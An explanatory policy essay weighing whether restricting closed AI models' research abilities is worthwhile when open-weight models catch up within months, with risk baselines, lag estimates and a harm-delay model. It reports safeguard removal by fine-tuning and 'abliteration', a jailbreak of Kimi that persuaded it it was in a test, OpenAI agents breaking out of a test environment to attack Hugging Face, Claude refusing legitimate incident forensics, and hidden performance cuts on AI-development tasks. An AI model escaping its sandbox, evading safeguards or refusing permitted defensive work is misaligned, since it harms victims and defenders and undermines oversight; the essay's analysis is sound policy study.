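# Open-weight AI models and the case for restricting research ability in closed ones

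## What is restricted, and what open weights change

Large language models are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text and practice tasks. The most capable models can now carry out parts of scientific research. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), withheld some abilities of their newest models from the public, because the skills that help a biologist design a medicine could also help someone make a weapon. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models tend to reach a given level of ability some months after the restricted ones, and people who agree about the danger disagree about whether the restrictions are worthwhile.

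### What a developer can do after release

A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a hosting company, and users reach it only through a controlled service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall them.

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer can't see their requests and has no account to close. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can still monitor its customers, but a customer who objects can run the same weights somewhere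 else.

Refusal also depends on who holds the weights. A closed model usually has two layers of it: training that makes the model decline harmful requests, and separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can trivially switch off the filters, and that fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can remove the trained refusals. They expect that tamper-resistant training can at best make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Hobbyists use the word "abliteration" for editing a model until it stops refusing. CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models. The count suggests that such editing is routine, but it doesn't measure how capable the edited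 models are.

Some mistakes come to light only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have taken back in the same way. A developer can also withdraw a closed model altogether. According to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company made an earlier model, Mythos 5, unavailable, then restored access for a set of US organisations once the US government had lifted export controls.

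None of this makes a closed model safe. Users can talk both closed and open models into misbehaving, and filters also block people who mean well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because Claude's safeguards had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. Others can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on its outputs. Anthropic says this happens to Claude at industrial scale, and that the copies can have Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

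### General research ability

General research ability is skill at the steps common to research in any science, such as forming a hypothesis, planning an experiment, finding out why it failed and analysing the data. Vaccine and weapon projects both need this ability, often for the same task.

Restricting research ability differs from blocking a list of hazardous topics. A list works when the danger is visible in the request, because a filter can look for the agents, recipes and attack methods that the developer has prohibited. A question about why a cell culture died, or which of two experiments to run next, may contain nothing that such a filter could catch. To limit the skill itself, a developer has to vet users, restrict certain types of work, or make the model worse at research for everyone. All three options burden honest scientists, which a topic list mostly avoids.

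A model's general skills can also give it specialist abilities without specialist tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design new proteins using only reasoning and code, work that used to require dedicated biology software and people trained to run it. An internal model matched or beat the specialised models on many design tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs of one model, GPT-6.2, showed evidence of binding to five targets. The evidence is OpenAI's own, and specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick candidates for the laboratory. Even so, a developer that withheld its protein software but released a general model like these would still be giving users the ability to design proteins.

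### Restrictions in force in late 2026

A restriction here means any limit on who may use a model's abilities or for what purpose, whether it works by vetting, refusal or monitoring. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable. It answered medical and elementary biology questions, but the service passed requests about life sciences research and development to Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. It did the same with several kinds of security work, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (code that makes use of a software flaw). Mythos had looser safeguards in these areas, but only vetted organisations could use it, and at first all of them were in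 the United States.

Access has mostly widened since then. In October Anthropic sorted its vetted security users into three tiers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Defense Access is for teams protecting their own systems, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers power grids, flight systems and the like, with the US government helping to review each applicant. On 9 November Anthropic replaced version 5.1 of both models with 5.2, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in security and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Fable now blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than it did in September, by Anthropic's count in early testing, but it still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with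 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic has published a test of how much the security tiers restrict. It ran another of its models, Opus 5.5, on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each at every level of access, with that level's safeguards in place. With no special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The test was small, but the model was the same throughout, so the whole difference comes from the safeguards.

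OpenAI divides access in a similar way. Its main model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses some requests in biology and security, and approved customers can get versions that refuse less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October for biology and drug development, has the same weights as Astra with no further training. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and Rosalind refused 9.4 per cent. To get Rosalind, an organisation has to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who logs in. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and validate software flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model went first to a small number of approved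 customers because of the damage it could do if misused.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, as are Astra and Rosalind. Anyone with the weights could choose the looser version or run the model with no safeguards, so restricting Mythos and Rosalind works only if the weights stay private.

Almost all of these limits target cyber and biological misuse, and they barely restrict research ability in general. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer, Anthropic reports 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point gap is noise, since Anthropic put the standard error on this test at about four points for the September models. The public therefore already has nearly all the general research skill that the test measures.

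Developers have come closest to restricting research itself in the field of AI. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic quietly lowered its performance on requests about developing large language models, such as work on training pipelines and chip design. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026). After users complained, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits on 10 June with ones that notify the user, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). For Fable 5.2, the company instead held back the model's gains during training in a few skills that could speed up AI development, and it says that related abilities such as coding did not suffer. Both cases cover a narrow part of one field, and a limit on general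 research ability across the sciences is still mainly a proposal.

### Risk, baselines and thresholds

Much of the dispute is about what to compare a restricted model with. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Marginal risk is the risk that one model or decision adds to what would exist without it. Writers measure marginal risk against either a world without modern AI (the pre-AI baseline) or the world with all the models already available (the post-AI baseline).

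The choice of measure can change how serious a risk looks. Suppose a group's chance of carrying out a certain attack within a year is 1 per cent without modern AI and 3 per cent with the models already available, and a new model raises it to 3.2 per cent. That absolute risk is 2.2 percentage points above the pre-AI baseline but only 0.2 points above the post-AI baseline. People who agree on all these figures may be alarmed if they use the first baseline and see no reason to restrict the new model if they use the second.

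Uplift is how much a model's help improves a person's chance of completing a task. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or limit release. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it kept the safeguards it had used for Mythos 5. Developers can also measure ability indirectly. On the biological-risk test mentioned above, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may be hiding. Rosalind scored 85 per cent this way, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, its second-highest level.

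The lag is the number of months between when a closed model first reaches a level of ability and when an open-weight model first does. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls a related period the "adaptation buffer". It runs from when people know that a dangerous ability is coming to when it is widely available.

### The frontier and the fixed target

A developer may restrict a model to limit access to the frontier, meaning the best model in existence at any time, or to a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to guide an untrained person through a particular dangerous procedure. The lag between closed and open-weight models matters differently to each aim. As long as open-weight models trail, restrictions on the newest closed models can keep the frontier out of general reach, because the restricted models are always newer than the open ones. Restrictions can keep a fixed level of ability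 out of general reach only until an open-weight model attains it, and from then on that level gets cheaper to reach.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, includes a security example from October 2026. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

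Whether to guard the frontier or a fixed level of capability depends on the threat. In computer security, attackers and defenders both use AI, so having the better model matters a lot and it makes sense to guard the frontier. Newer models do not make a pathogen harder to produce, so for biological weapons the fixed level matters. A restriction there will eventually stop working, when open-weight models reach that level, even if frontier models stay closed forever.

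The dates for 2026 show how short the interval can be. In early April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview under strictly limited distribution, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 became available to the public on 9 June, with the biology and security restrictions in place. In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability. If that gap holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with the same cyber skill was due in October or November 2026, and one that matches Mythos 5.1 is due in March or April 2027. The lag in research ability may be longer or shorter. What does a limit imposed in April achieve before the open-weight model arrives, and does it achieve anything afterwards?

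## The objection that restrictions achieve little once open models catch up

Sceptics argue that restricting closed models achieves little before open-weight models catch up and nothing afterwards, while burdening honest users throughout. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made a version of this argument on X in July 2026, writing that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). PC Gamer reported that in 2025, while arguing for lighter regulation, he had put Chinese models perhaps "three to six months" behind American ones.

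Security specialists made a related case in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*. Dozens of specialists, including Katie Moussouris, signed an open letter against the order, CyberScoop reports. They called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SC Media, and listed Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among those with similar abilities. They also said Chinese open-weight models were just months behind the best American ones, iTnews reports.

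The signatories were contesting a government order, and both they and Sacks were talking about security work. To count against a developer's own limits on research ability, the argument needs five premises:

1. The dangerous ability is a fixed level of skill, and skill beyond that level adds little danger.
2. Open-weight models reach that level within months of the first closed model.
3. A malicious user can obtain the open copy and run it.
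4. An attacker who needs a year or more to prepare loses little by waiting for the open copy.
5. The restriction costs legitimate users something every day.

Anyone who accepts all five should conclude that the restriction delays few attackers and burdens everyone else.

### The fixed level of danger

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* considers fixed levels of AI ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Once a level has been reached, reaching it again gets cheaper over time. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to contain a fixed ability indefinitely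 would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She also thinks opponents of restriction are wrong to end the argument there, because the ability is still dangerous after it spreads.

Her examples are specific tasks, which the premise fits better than it fits research in general. Growing a known pathogen takes a certain amount of skill, and a group that already has enough gains little from a better assistant. But someone trying to design a new pathogen might gain from every improvement. Anthropic cited this kind of threat as a reason for its biology limits on Fable 5. It pointed to a 2026 assessment in which US intelligence agencies warned that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats", and it noted that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The premise therefore probably holds for amateurs copying a known pathogen,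 but it is doubtful for a state laboratory.

Computer security is mostly a contest at the frontier. But Toner counts attacks on infrastructure as a fixed-level threat, and a control system that nobody updates does stay just as easy to break into.

### Why abilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper. It writes a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training and f is how efficiently that money becomes performance. Efficiency improves because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result.

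When efficiency improves, any given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Any given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can move further ahead (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. At first only the large company can afford a new ability. The medium-sized company can afford it later, and the individual last, but by then the large company has a much better model.

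The access effect is why a fixed ability doesn't stay exclusive, as the objection holds, and the performance effect is why the frontier can.

Pilz and colleagues also report that the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates cut the cost of a fixed result by about 72 per cent a year. At that pace, a result that cost $1,000 in 2017 would have cost about $6 in 2021. In the paper's example, the cost of reaching 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, fell from over $1,000 to $5. The evidence is thinner for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about two-thirds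 a year.

These figures stop at 2022 and cover training, which the developer pays for. An attacker who downloads a finished model pays only to run it. The closest recent measure of that cost is Epoch AI's estimate that frontier performance takes a year or less to reach a consumer graphics card, faster than the "couple of years" Toner gives for much the same step.

Secrecy slows the spread of methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep their methods secret, new techniques spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and rivals who make the same discovery. Distillation gets around this secrecy because the copier needs only the closed model's answers. A restriction may slow distillation in the field it covers, since a model that declines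 biology research tasks gives the copier no answers to train on. Restrictions may therefore lengthen the lag between closed and open models somewhat, though people who raise the objection usually treat that lag as fixed. General skills such as coding and reasoning would still transfer.

Open models catch up only if developers decide to publish their weights. One developer pays for training, and everyone else gets the model for free. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Many companies can afford that, though the most capable models cost far more. American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese developer publishes, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out. The premise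 that open-weight models follow within months therefore depends partly on companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, the cost of reaching a given level of ability would keep falling, but fewer abilities would reach the public as downloadable weights.

Estimates of the lag vary even within one field. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for cyber ability, but Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports two security evaluations from June 2026 in which Chinese systems matched the best American ones. The lag in research ability needs to be measured separately.

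### Running the open copy

The largest open-weight models are easy to download but hard to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion because it publishes such models. But the technical point is sound, and it is a problem for the objection, because the people who would gain most from a model's help, those who know least, are also the least able to run a very large one.

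Several things make open-weight models easier to misuse. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result, so later users need no skill in fine-tuning. A group can rent machines from an ordinary cloud provider. A user may not even need to run the model or alter its weights. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions by tampering with the instructions that govern its replies and persuading it that it was in a test environment. Within a week, according to the report, the model was producing material on bombs, nerve agents and bioweapons. The report does not show that this material was accurate, so it is better evidence that the refusals were weak than that the answers were useful.

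The premise therefore holds for an organised group with some money, but not for a lone amateur until a model that fits on an ordinary computer has the same ability.

### What an attacker loses by waiting

How much a restriction delays an attack depends on how long the attack takes and when the group needs a model's help. Suppose a group begins a two-year biological project when a restricted model is released, and an open-weight model catches up seven months later. If the group spends its first ten months finding premises, buying equipment and learning basic techniques, and needs a model mainly to work out why its later experiments fail, the restriction doesn't delay it. If the group needs help choosing a method before it can begin, the restriction could delay it by the full seven months.

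For a slow biological project, the objection depends mostly on whether the group can wait for open models to catch up. If it can, even a long lag hardly matters, because the group can prepare in the meantime. Whether it can wait depends on when in the project the help matters most and whether the group would keep working during the lag, neither of which a developer can easily observe. General research ability is most useful for diagnosing failures, which supports the objection because failures come after the work has begun. The case for restriction is stronger when a group needs expert advice to plan the work from the start.

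A cyberattack can be over in days. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack lasted about four days, with two days of reconnaissance, one quiet day and one day of intense activity. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the agents took some 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a product called Artifactory, and the product's maker has since fixed the flaw. An attacker who had waited seven months for an open model of the same ability would have had to find another way out.

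The premise about waiting fails against an attack like this, so the objection holds only if open-weight models are already about as good as the restricted ones. That is why the signatories of the June letter pointed to a model that anyone could download that day. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes test results from May that suggest how much a short lead can matter. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, solved 54, so an attacker one version behind would have had less than half as many working attacks. Every other combination of model and software tested solved fewer than 15.

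### The cost to legitimate users

The premise that restrictions burden honest people every day is the easiest to document. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic says this was deliberate, because sophisticated actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. In August the company changed the safeguards to let through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, this cut the number of biology requests that Fable handed to another model by about 85 per cent. Much of the burden in the first two months came from filters that caught harmless questions, and Anthropic could remove it while keeping its limits on research. The remaining burden falls on biologists whose research tasks Fable still blocks.

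The Hugging Face incident is the case that critics of restrictions cite most. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected an intrusion, and investigators then tried to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code in bulk. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini.

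The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. In hours, they rebuilt the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys, work that usually takes days. Because they ran the model themselves, no attacker data or credentials left the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need tools that will examine malicious code during an incident. Sacks said the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Nvidia used the case to launch an alliance for open security tools, and Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The July industry letter, which more than 70 companies signed, also argued that defenders need open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed,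 saying that where attackers have a strong advantage, open access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, Help Net Security reports.

Hugging Face was more cautious than many of the people who cite it. It wrote in its disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that gave approved defenders fuller access, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. These might also have helped, but a company has to apply before a break-in begins to benefit.

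The case is good evidence that restrictions can seriously harm honest users at the worst time. It doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up. OpenAI's closed models, including an unreleased prototype, carried out the attack after OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for a test. GLM-5.2 analysed the log of the attack, which is a different and probably easier task than carrying it out.

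### Measuring marginal risk in six steps

To show that a restriction has little benefit, the objection needs an estimate of marginal risk, not just evidence that the restriction has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for making such an estimate. They designed it for open-weight models and individual kinds of misuse, but applying it to general research ability shows which parts of the estimate are missing.

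1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. General research ability isn't a threat in this sense, so an analyst has to pick a case, such as a small group growing a known pathogen or a state laboratory designing a new one. Kapoor and colleagues complain that writers on cyber risk often lump together different threats, such as creating malware and finding software flaws. A single estimate for research ability would lump together many more.

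2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models. For the small group, this is what it could do with textbooks, web search and closed models. Studies by RAND and OpenAI did not find that people with language models were significantly better at finding information for making bioweapons than people with only the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Those studies tested the search for information, with models that are now more than two years old. A research assistant in 2026 would help mostly after the search, when the experiments go wrong.

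3. List the defences that already exist. In biology these include checks on orders of synthetic DNA, control of materials and monitoring for outbreaks, and none of them depends on who holds a model's weights, as refusals, filters and account bans do.

4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with an open model, and they judged the added risk low. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot misuse, because looking for flaws is normal work for a defender. Research questions pose the same problem, and if monitoring rarely tells an honest biologist from a dangerous one, releasing the weights removes little protection.

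5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Software companies can run the same tools on their own code and fix the flaws, and they have better access to their systems than an intruder does. Biology looks worse. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one.

6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The low estimate for cyber risk assumed that defenders would go on having better access to the best tools. In July 2026 Hugging Face's investigators had worse access than the intruder. For research ability, the main assumptions are that the lag is short, that models with equal scores give equal help, and that difficulty with experiments is what holds dangerous groups back.

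For general research ability, most of the missing evidence concerns the existing risk and the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published studies of misuse against the steps in their method and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right but can't by itself establish an added risk. Likewise, without evidence on both risks, supporters of the objection can't establish that lifting a restriction would add little risk. The method also has no step for weighing benefits against risks, so the burden on biologists and defenders has to be considered separately.

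The objection also reverses the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much an open-weight model adds in a world that already has closed models, search engines and older software tools. Critics of restriction ask how much an unrestricted closed model would add in a world that already has open-weight models. The method allows other baselines, even hypothetical ones, but an answer to one question doesn't answer the other. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that open-weight models added little to cyber risk in 2024, partly because attackers already had other tools. An unrestricted closed model in 2026 adds only what the best open model can't do, so its effect depends on the size of its lead. If the two are equal, each adds almost nothing to the other, which is why some critics of this approach reject rivals' releases as a baseline.

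## The reply that a delay of months is worth having

One answer to the objection is that open-weight models will catch up, but the months before they do are still valuable. Toner gave the fullest version in 2025, in response to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to permanently keep terrorists from getting AI they could misuse. They proposed tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into the models.

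Toner shares the worry behind the plan. She thinks AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society can't reliably stop them. A single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects a permanent ban because the cost of building AI with any given ability keeps falling.

Toner proposes instead that society use the adaptation buffer, the time before a foreseen ability becomes widely available, to prepare its defences. She argues that the world may be harder to attack by the end of that time, whereas the objection assumes that a patient attacker loses almost nothing by waiting.

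She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay an ability becoming widely available. She favours limited efforts of this kind, and counts the common practice of keeping the newest models private as one of them. Developers of open-weight models can also delay the spread of an ability, as Moonshot did in October 2026 when it cut the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

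The other way is to forecast the ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 she judged the forecast already clear for one ability, helping novices make known pathogens. The buffer for that ability had therefore begun, and by the end of 2026 defenders had had more than a year to prepare.

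Most of what she suggests doing with the time is ordinary public work. In computer security, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, using the best models in defensive software before attackers have models as good, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations. Several of these measures need no AI, so better models may not speed them up much.

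### Measures that work whoever holds the weights

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more systematic way to find such measures by dividing the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In one of their examples, a developer builds a model that writes convincing emails (development) and the public gets access to it (diffusion). A criminal uses it to send fake messages to an arms manufacturer's staff (use) and gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a hostile state, which copies a weapon (impact).

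Restrictions on models act on development and diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues call everything that acts later adaptation, and they sort it by the step it interrupts:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can hide its staff's contact details, and courts can punish offenders.
- Defence lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds. Staff can learn to recognise fake messages, and the company can limit who is able to open sensitive files.
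- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company can plant misleading documents among the real ones.

The same division applies to biology, though the paper gives no biological example. DNA suppliers refusing suspicious orders is avoidance, vaccination is defence, and spare hospital capacity is remedy. These measures work equally well whether an attacker has a closed model, an open one or none. They also help when someone steals a closed model's weights or gets around its safeguards, and they burden honest researchers less than a model that won't discuss virology.

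Adaptation has its own delays. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses responses, puts them in place and checks whether they work. Putting responses in place can stall because too few people understand the problem, institutions lack money or staff, or countries fail to coordinate. With smoking, their example, society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. They recommend, among other things, staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model. This gives society time and lets the developer see how people use the model before everyone has it.

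### A simple model of what the delay buys

A small illustrative calculation shows when a delay of months matters, though no one has measured its inputs for research ability. Suppose a closed model with a dangerous ability appears today. An equally capable open-weight model will follow in L months, and a defence that makes the ability harmless will take D months. Without a restriction, misuse would cause the same amount of harm each month until the defence is ready. Restricting the closed model prevents a share s of that misuse until the open model arrives.

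Without the restriction, the world suffers D months of harm. With it, the world avoids a share s of the harm for L months, or for D months if the defence is ready first. The share of the total harm avoided is therefore

s × min(L, D) / D

where min(L, D) means the smaller of the two. Take a restriction that stops 90 per cent of misuse (s = 0.9). If the lag is 4 months and the defence takes 18, it avoids 0.9 × 4 / 18, or 20 per cent of the harm. With a lag of 9 months it avoids 45 per cent. With a lag of 4 months and a defence that takes only 3, it avoids the full 90 per cent, and any further lag adds nothing.

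A restriction that avoids 20 per cent of the harm may still be worthwhile if the harm would be very large. The model leaves out what honest users lose in the meantime, which would have to be weighed against the harm avoided.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that work on the defence starts today whether or not the developer restricts the model. If a restriction makes the danger look remote, defenders may start later than they would have after a public release. In the case with a lag of 4 months and a defence that takes 18, the restriction prevents 3.6 months' worth of harm, but each month that defenders start late adds one month's worth. If they start 4 months late, the restriction does slightly more harm than good.

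*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) draws the same warning from China's experience of Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people were unvaccinated. When it lifted its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed.

Defenders can also start earlier. If a good forecast lets them begin six months before the closed model appears, they face 12 months of harm instead of 18, even with no restriction. Adding the restriction reduces this to 8.4 months. In this case, an extra month of warning prevents one month of harm and an extra month of lag prevents 0.9, so Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer have nearly the same effect per month. Forecasting has the advantage of taking nothing away from honest users, but it helps only if defenders act on a forecast as they would on a released model.

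The other assumption is that attackers stopped by the restriction don't simply wait for the open model. Suppose half of them do. With a lag of 4 months and a defence that takes 18, the share of harm avoided falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and if all of them wait it falls to zero. But if the defence takes only 3 months, it is in place before they return, and the restriction still avoids 90 per cent of the harm. A delay that ends before the defence is ready therefore achieves little against patient attackers, but it is still useful against impatient or opportunistic ones.

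Real defences also tend to arrive gradually. If harm falls steadily to zero over the 18 months, a four-month restriction covers the worst part of the period and avoids about 36 per cent of the harm instead of 20. This favours restriction if the most useful defences come first.

### How long defences take

In software, the time needed depends on what counts as ready. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that serious flaws found by one of its models took two weeks to fix on average. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic published it only weeks after most of the flaws were reported. If it averages only the fixes finished by then, it leaves out the slow ones.

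After developers fix a flaw, distributors have to release the fix and administrators have to install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, that could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. The developers of the Linux kernel fixed it in mid-October 2026, but on 31 October two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their own versions as vulnerable. Anthropic says that Claude wrote a working attack on servers that accept multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths, and a security researcher's scans found about 2.1 million servers reachable that way. Hackaday also reports that the US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix for a different flaw, in the remote-login program OpenSSH, that attackers were already using.

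Some equipment may never get a fix. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) includes an interview about securing connected devices that run for 20 years, and a firewall maker's appeal to customers to replace an old product range immediately. D is therefore a matter of weeks for a single flaw in a well-run system, but years for everything connected to the internet.

Attackers also exploit flaws before a fix is available. According to Help Net Security, a group that Google suspects of links to China exploited a flaw in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before the fix was released. In another operation Google described, an AI system turned a newly released fix into a working attack with no human involved. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers reach anyone who is slow to install it.

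The best-known lead times for biological defences come from government orders and the Covid pandemic. Covid vaccines took about 11 months, from the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 to the first Western authorisations that December. The US national programme to detect the virus in sewage began in September 2020, about eight months after the country's first confirmed case, and expanding its coverage took longer.

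DNA screening depended on regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for rules, and officials set April 2025 as the date when federally funded researchers would have to start buying from suppliers that screen their orders. That was 18 months after the order, and the requirement covered only purchases made with federal money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules.

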